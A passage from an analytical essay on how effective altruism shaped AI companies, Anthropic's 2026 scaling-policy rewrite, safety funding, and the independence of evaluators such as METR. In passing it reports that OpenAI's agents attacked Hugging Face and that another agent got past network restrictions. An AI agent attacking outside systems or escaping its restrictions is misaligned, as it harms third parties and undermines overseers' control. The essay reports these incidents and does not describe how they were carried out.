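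The claim that effective altruism caused the dismissal is therefore weak, though the movement's ideas may have affected how some directors behaved afterwards. When executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. The board reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Directors who cared mainly about investors would be unlikely to have considered either outcome. But OpenAI's charter put humanity ahead of investors, so a director could have taken the same position without any interest in effective altruism.

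More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same difficulty, because its power over the board would do little if most of the staff would leave with Dario Amodei.

OpenAI's safety researchers also lost influence over the next few months. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. A contributor to the forum thread that quotes Karnofsky's interview pointed out that this would soon be a small share of the total, because the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 0.06 per cent of the 2027 total (0.2 ÷ 4.2⁴). OpenAI disbanded the team in May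 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, moved to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had tried to bind itself in advance with its first responsible scaling policy, from 2023. That policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

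That changed on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations. A week earlier, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported that Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

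| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't provide the safeguards a model needs | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw or delete the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same rule | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
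| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Same rule | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must admit the risk and press the US government to act | May proceed, but must explain its reasons in a risk report |

The remaining promises to delay cover only models that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. If the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the promise to delay while ahead will seldom apply for long.

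Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had given ambiguous results, the American government had shown little interest in regulating AI for safety, and more capable models would need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited the research institute RAND's judgement that nobody can yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

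Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and had argued for it for about a year. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic put its biological safeguards in place in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused in this situation would appear to be raising a false alarm.

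He also says that under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think the company ever made an unreasonable call. This is a good argument against rules so strict that a company dreads applying them, and an equally good one for having someone else do the assessment. Anthropic still does the assessment itself. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is highly capable and the company has significantly redacted the report.

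Many critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. One of them, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had said this when he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI capabilities forward, and had told him to hold it to the policy instead. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people this impression, but replies that the policy always allowed for exceptions. The 2023 exception was very narrow, however. Williams and Freund note that it applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and that Anthropic widened it in later versions. People who relied on the original promise therefore have a fair complaint.

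It is less clear that AI became more dangerous as a result. Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it should admit this rather than leave in place a promise it would break. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months. But Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

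The old policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because filters that reliably block such requests need work from many teams, which would otherwise have had other priorities. He is less sure that it improved security. He thinks it led Anthropic to spend more on preventing the theft of models, but perhaps to neglect more ordinary weaknesses. His optimism about the new policy depends partly on whether public goals can motivate staff as effectively as the threat of a pause did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision of the new policy, took effect on 8 July 2026.

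### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice for safety began in the same month that it dropped the promise. It withheld its Mythos models from general release so that selected partners could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's claim that this probably lost Anthropic much of its lead but gave many companies time to secure their systems. If Amodei is right, a company can make real sacrifices without having promised to. But delaying a release does not necessarily slow the race, because a developer can keep using the model to help build the next one.

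Pausing training is a more direct way to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so briefly. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August and later delayed its next large model by at least six weeks.

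In February Karnofsky had written that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. These pauses don't prove him wrong, since they were short and most followed accidents. They also give limited support to the strategy of influencing companies from within. OpenAI paused too, more than two years after the directors with ties to effective altruism had left, so accidents and public pressure can restrain a company without the movement's help. But METR, which has ties to the movement, investigated the attack, and employees across the industry had called for the means to slow down. Some of those employees may have taken their jobs because they worried about AI.

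### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, thinks Anthropic's restraint looks less impressive next to everything else it does. Mowshowitz reproduces his list of nine complaints, four of which concern growth: Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research, and reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.

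The other five concern rules and public statements. Calvin objects to the 2026 scaling policy and to a separate framework, written to comply with the law, that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objects to the leaked draft bill and to the company's remark about doing safety from second place. Finally, he cites a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

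Amodei replied that Anthropic raises standards by example, in what he calls a "race to the top", and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He described the four items about growth as ordinary business from before his September call for a slowdown. He also listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support, such as withholding Mythos.

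Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't show that the company hasn't accelerated AI. A company can give up billions of dollars in sales to Chinese firms without slowing AI down, and buying more computing power can speed it up even if the purchase is ordinary business. The items Amodei calls ordinary are also what a company needs to stay at the frontier. If the race to the top works only for companies at the frontier, its benefits have to be large enough to make up for the added speed.

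Mowshowitz thinks the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If developers mainly need to be competent and to care about safety, Anthropic's faults seem fixable. If alignment is much harder than that, even a conscientious company will fail, and any speed it added to AI development will have made things worse.

### How safety research made AI more useful

Critics also blame safety researchers for some of the progress in AI. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed that this method could teach an AI system tasks that nobody knew how to define with a formula. Christiano and Amodei were technical advisers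 to Open Philanthropy at the time.

The technique advanced alignment by helping models do what people wanted, which also made it commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Several of Anthropic's founders had also helped build GPT-3 and show that models improve predictably with more computing power. That finding gave companies a reason to spend much more on computing power.

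Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had probably done more good than harm. He thought companies would soon have found other ways to make the models useful, and that a delay would have left people unaware of what the models could do, making later progress more sudden. He may be right about the long run, but the timing still matters to anyone who thinks safety researchers need more time.

The objection that safety research speeds up AI applies more to some kinds of research than others. Methods that make a model more helpful usually make it easier to sell. Filters that block dangerous requests annoy some customers, and tests for deception mainly reveal unwelcome problems. A funder who worries about speeding up AI can therefore favour work that companies would not otherwise pay for.

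### Founding companies to make AI safer

The charge that safety advocates multiplied the competitors applies to more companies than Anthropic. The founders of DeepMind met one of their first big investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever left it in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He was partly teasing an opponent, but he cited Yudkowsky's part in getting DeepMind funded and in the decision to start OpenAI.

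The usual reply is that others would have built the same systems. There is good evidence for this. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had its own advanced chatbot before ChatGPT came out. But Google had been slow to release it, partly because mistakes could have damaged its reputation, and it moved much faster once OpenAI took the lead. Somebody would almost certainly have released a popular chatbot eventually, but it is unclear how much later.

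Whether taking part made AI safer depends partly on how much it sped up development, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 per cent, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Bringing dangerous AI forward by a year then raises the risk from 18 per cent to 20, and bringing it forward by three months raises the risk by about half a point. If careful companies have reduced the risk by one point in other ways, taking part was worthwhile if it brought AI forward by three months, but harmful if it did so by a year.

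Every competitor can also make the excuse that the race would have happened without it. Suppose any two of three companies are enough to start a race. Each can then make this excuse truthfully, but there would have been no race if all three had stayed out. People close to the movement have helped to fund, found or staff several of the competing AI companies, so defenders of the strategy have to compare what happened with a world in which the movement had helped none of them, not just show that each decision made little difference by itself.

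### What evidence would help

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if effective altruists had not taken part. The benefits of their involvement are also hard to see, partly because companies keep most of their internal arguments secret. But some evidence exists, and more could come out.

Rivals' records would help measure the acceleration. If OpenAI or Google brought a release forward or increased its spending because of something Anthropic was about to do, emails and board papers from the time should mention it. Sutskever's testimony became public only because of a lawsuit, and other lawsuits may reveal more. If the records show that companies set their schedules with only Google or China in mind, the charge against Anthropic is weaker.

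The spread of safeguards is easier to study. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar scaling policies within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. But the British government asked developers for such policies before its 2023 summit at Bletchley, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic deserves clearer credit for practices that governments hadn't requested, such as filters against biological weapons, if other developers adopted them after seeing that they worked.

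Researchers can check in the same way whether other companies adopt the weaker promises. Anthropic will not have caused every later retreat, because OpenAI said in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would be much stronger evidence of harm if several companies abandoned promises to pause and cited Anthropic as the reason.

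Outside evaluators could provide the most direct evidence of how much safety staff influence their companies. They could record what the staff asked for, what it would have cost and what managers decided, and publish the totals after a delay to protect trade secrets. If managers regularly approved expensive safety requests before an accident forced them to act, people like Carlsmith would have a good reason to stay.

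## Money, networks and independent judgement

Outside evaluators can help answer these questions only if people trust them, and many people don't. People who work for the evaluators, for the charities that fund safety research and on the safety teams of AI companies often know one another well, and some of the field's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Critics on the right say this network has campaigned to slow AI down, while some advocates of a pause say it protects Anthropic.

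### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving is the largest charitable funder in the field. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the expected total for 2026 at over $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

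Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation. That speed makes sense if transformative AI is a few years away, but it leaves a handful of people with great influence over the field.

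Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided about four-fifths of the money Coefficient directed across all its causes in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor. He reported $51 million of grants in 2024, mainly for work on existential risk, and made much of this funding through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he also led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million from investors including Moskovitz. That same year Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million.

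FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic for a stake that later came to roughly 8 per cent. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

Developers spend far more than any of these donors. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about 42 times what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. Even if spread over a decade, Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power would cost 50 times Coefficient's expected 2026 total each year. The companies also fund their own safety research, but those researchers answer to an employer that wants to sell the models. Charitable donors pay for much of the work done independently of the companies, so it is important to know who the people doing that work answer to.

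### What Anthropic's flotation changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the IPO has enriched people who believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go.

Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Early in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion and *Forbes* thought each founder owned about 1.8 per cent, Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. With the same holdings, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion (7 × 0.018 × 0.8 × 965), less any dilution since then. If the founders gave a tenth of that to AI safety over ten years, that would be almost $1 billion a year, about as much as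 Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. But the share price could collapse, or the founders could take decades to give the money away.

Other employees have money to give too. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Shultz quotes, spoke to dozens of them and found that when they discussed the flotation, they mostly talked about which charities to support. Some of that money will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees signed up for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

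Karnofsky has acknowledged the conflict this creates. Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but he noted that its employees could become "a major source of donations" for the non-profits best placed to review it. A charity can have a financial interest in Anthropic without owning shares. An evaluator with a budget of $40 million might get half of it from people whose wealth is in Anthropic stock and who give away a fixed share of that wealth each year. If it published a report that cut the share price by 20 per cent, it would lose $4 million, a tenth of its budget, even if none of its donors objected to the report.

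Some groups could feel this pressure before they receive any money. Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and is encouraging its grantees to expand now so that they can use the funds well. An organisation that has hired 50 people in the hope of Anthropic money has a reason not to offend potential donors.

### How independent is METR?

METR has the closest access to Anthropic of any outside evaluator, so its independence matters most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, or hold shares in it.

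METR takes no money from AI companies and says it cannot accept donations that their employees make or direct. Its rule used to be looser. METR's head, Beth Barnes, wrote on the EA Forum (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR still accepts a large amount of free access to the companies' models. It could perhaps raise the money to pay for this access, but it couldn't do much of its work if the companies denied it access altogether.

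METR's ban on donations covers employees but not investors. METR's published list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt also invested in Anthropic in 2021. It also includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's. The wording of the ban might allow Anthropic employees' money to reach METR through a pooled fund, because the fund's managers would direct the gift.

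In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the bigger accusation that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. *Forbes* has reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit in early 2025, and has put the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at the May valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger says they did not go to Coefficient. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on METR's list, though the list isn't complete. Bass's claim spread further than the better-documented link through Tallinn.

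METR also has personal ties to the people it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same by this standard. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) adds that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei.

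METR reports its conflicts of interest using AEF-1, a 19-page standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the much shorter rules of medical journals and finds several gaps. AEF-1's checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the assessment, but not whether she left it last month or hopes to join it next month. *PNAS* asks about the previous four years. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before the flotation, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, so METR hadn't hidden it, but it had let someone assess a possible future employer.

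Evaluators from outside the movement have conflicts too. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which announced in 2025 that it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic had invested. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Under the American Heart Association's stricter rules, a panel member with ties to a competing company may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

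Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable person who knew about it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most people probably would if an evaluator were negotiating for a job with the company under review. That doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, or in which direction they might be biased. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI could kill everyone might make her too alarmed. A second team without these ties could assess the same model, and a consistent difference between the two teams' findings would be much better evidence of bias than a list of personal connections.

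### Fellowships, journalism and elections

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December it reported that RAND, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. *Politico* also reported that people close to the movement were helping to shape Rishi Sunak's plans for AI in London, partly through a government taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. METR now lists that institute among its funders.

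The fellows work for politicians, who can ignore their advice. But an office without its own AI specialist may rely heavily on one who costs it nothing. *Politico* also reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society. Researchers could estimate the effect of this access by comparing how members with each kind of fellow voted on AI before and after the fellow arrived.

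Donors also pay for journalism. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its articles. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also supports reporters at other outlets. The Dossier, which is hostile to effective altruism, says the centre pays the salary of an NBC reporter who wrote about its investigation. Readers should know about such an arrangement, but they can't tell from it whether the reporter got anything wrong.

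Safety groups have also begun to pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute states on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI's own videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

Industry groups do the same less openly. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the campaigner Tyler Johnston connected the group to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", that pretended to be enemies. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks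 before the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home.

Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. The committee launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because the resulting laws would regulate Anthropic, its gift supports Sacks's suspicions more than a charity's grants do. The number of winning candidates would be a poor measure of either side's influence, because committees often back people who would have won anyway.

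### How the community forms its beliefs

Money could also affect people's judgement more subtly, by influencing which questions they study and whose answers they hear. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors analysed how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, whose efforts to recruit people and produce knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might learn about AI risk from a careers adviser, join a forum, win an essay prize and then get a grant to do research that the next student will read.

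This kind of study can describe how beliefs spread, but it can't measure how often people accept weak arguments because their friends do. Ahmed and her colleagues didn't compare AI safety with another young field either. Climate scientists and economists also train their successors, fund one another's work and meet at the same conferences.

Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI safety researchers get little feedback on which strategies work, because some of the harms these researchers worry about may only appear in the future. They also report a criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture", and attribute this partly to the rationalist community's early influence. A mistaken belief shared across the field could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one in malaria research, where somebody would notice that children kept falling ill.

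*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Even so, his confidence interval suggests that fewer than 28 per cent of alignment papers cite such checks. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or the remaining risks, so their authors were open about doubts that nobody else had yet tested.

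The community's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has sometimes paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that informed its staff's thinking about AI risk. One joint winner argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become dangerous suddenly. A runner-up put the chance that models would become deceptive by default below 1 per cent. Coefficient is also the majority funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk from AI. These examples count against the idea that the funder pays only for alarming answers. But its staff judged the essays, and it has greatly increased its spending on AI safety since then.

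### Was there a coordinated campaign?

In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) argues that they exploited the attack on Hugging Face, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The table lists some of the documented links and the questions they leave open.

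| Documented link | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill on AI shutdowns two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Anthropic ranks second on his list of contributors | Whether anyone at Anthropic asked for the bill. American companies can't give to candidates directly, so such lists count gifts from employees and company committees |
| Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, helped to organise the letter | Whether a funder told them to. The letter had open organisational support from both |
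| Guidelight's Page Hedley worked at Longview in 2024–25, and Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund | What the money had to do with him, since the fund closed in 2022 |
| Guidelight's Steven Adler donated to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic supports | Whether he did more than back candidates he agreed with |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Whether its support depended on Encode's position |

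These links show that people with similar views know one another, take money from the same donors and work together. Letters with over 1,000 signatures need organisers, and advocates of every cause react quickly to events that help their argument. Wang makes the stronger claim that someone planned the episode. To support that, he would need evidence such as an instruction from a donor, a grant that depended on backing a slowdown, or messages planning Coxon's resignation before it happened. He also repeats the mistake of describing the letter as a call for a slowdown. The episode began with an attack by OpenAI's agents, which did not depend on planning by effective altruists.

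DataRepublican, a pseudonymous writer, announced a large map of the movement's network after Coxon's post drew a claimed 170 million views. She argues that effective altruists think any non-zero chance of extinction can justify almost anything, and that they want to control both AI development and AI safety. The reasoning she attributes to them resembles Pascal's mugging, which many effective altruists also reject. Carlsmith, for one, opposes the concentration of power she describes.

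A map can also make ordinary acquaintance look like a plot. In a field of 1,000 people where everyone knows 50 others, chosen at random, each of one person's acquaintances would have a 5 per cent chance of knowing any particular stranger. The chance that two strangers share an acquaintance would therefore be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, whether or not anyone was coordinating them. If most people in the field also took grants from the same few donors, the map would look even more suspicious.

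Two other episodes do suggest concealment. According to The Dossier, NBC News confirmed that staff of the Center for AI Safety, which has received over $12 million from Coefficient, founded Humans First, a group meant to make AI safety more appealing to conservatives. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, which offers organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts, names no donors on its website. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. A group that presents itself as a grassroots movement should disclose who founded and funds it.

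Some critics think the warnings are marketing for the AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that AI researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger by 2013. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, belongs to the community he is defending, but readers can check both points. Yoshua Bengio's case is more complicated because his research group, LawZero, has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. But he had been warning about extinction for two years before he founded it, so those grants can't explain his change of mind.

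If the warnings were marketing, the companies would presumably want their staff to repeat them. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* says that the companies instead discourage employees from discussing extinction, especially at Anthropic, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak out.

### PauseAI's opposite complaint

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, accuses the same donors of holding back the slowdown movement. Transformer reports her saying that Coefficient doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a milder version of the complaint to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

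The incentive she describes exists. If a pause halved Anthropic's value, a non-profit with 0.8 per cent of the company would lose almost $4 billion in potential grants, about four times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Moskovitz would be no poorer personally, but people who run foundations care about their endowments. Coefficient also has close personal ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky.

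However, Coefficient might have turned PauseAI down for other reasons. Its grantmakers may think that small protests achieve little, or that a complete halt is the wrong policy. Anthropic's investors also don't seem to protect the company as a rule. Tallinn, another early backer, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode, where Calvin wrote his list of complaints about Anthropic. Elmore's explanation would be much more plausible if Coefficient turned down all groups that could seriously hurt Anthropic commercially but didn't have PauseAI's other disadvantages, while funding similar work aimed at OpenAI.

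### Rules that outsiders could check

Most of these arguments depend on motives that nobody else can see. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) instead asks whether the public has good reason to trust the arrangement, whatever the people in it intend. He asks how readers would feel if charities set up by oil investors funded the evaluators of oil companies. Clear rules would also help honest evaluators, because they could give the public a better reason to trust them than their own good character.

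| What outsiders want to know | Present practice | A rule they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an evaluator's donors own AI shares | AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes private | Evaluators publish the AI holdings of every large donor |
| Whether staff recently worked for the company or want to | AEF-1's checklist asks about current work | Staff disclose ties from the past four years, and step aside during job talks |
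| Whether a competitor controls the evaluator | AEF-1 requires disclosure of its shares | The standard forbids competitor control |
| Whether a bad report could end an evaluator's access | The company chooses its evaluators | An outside body chooses them for a fixed term |
| Whether a grantmaker is close to a grantee | Staff disclose their ties internally | The funder publishes relevant ties with each large grant |
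| Whether safety findings hold up | None of Navaie's ten papers cited an independent check | Funders pay other teams to repeat important studies |

Grantmakers already collect some of this information. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers that might create a conflict, and to update the list every year. Berger publicly disclosed in his 2025 letter that his wife works for MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds. Publishing such ties would intrude on some people's privacy, so it may be reasonable to require it only for large grants and to let grantmakers describe a friendship without naming the friend.

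The evaluators' funding is harder to fix, because almost everyone with the money and interest to fund them has a stake in the outcome. One option is a levy on developers. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with annual sales of $100 billion would pay $100 million a year. By comparison, METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos. A public body could collect the levy and choose the evaluators, so that no developer could stop paying after a bad report. Auditors take fees from the companies they check, but the law sets rules for their independence and a regulator can punish violations.

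A levy would also give the government more influence over the findings. An administration could choose evaluators who would support its claim that the danger is a hoax, or who would give it an excuse to seize control of the companies. Charities could therefore keep funding some evaluators while the levy paid for others, and both groups could have the same access to the models. Each group would then have a reason to look for the other's mistakes.
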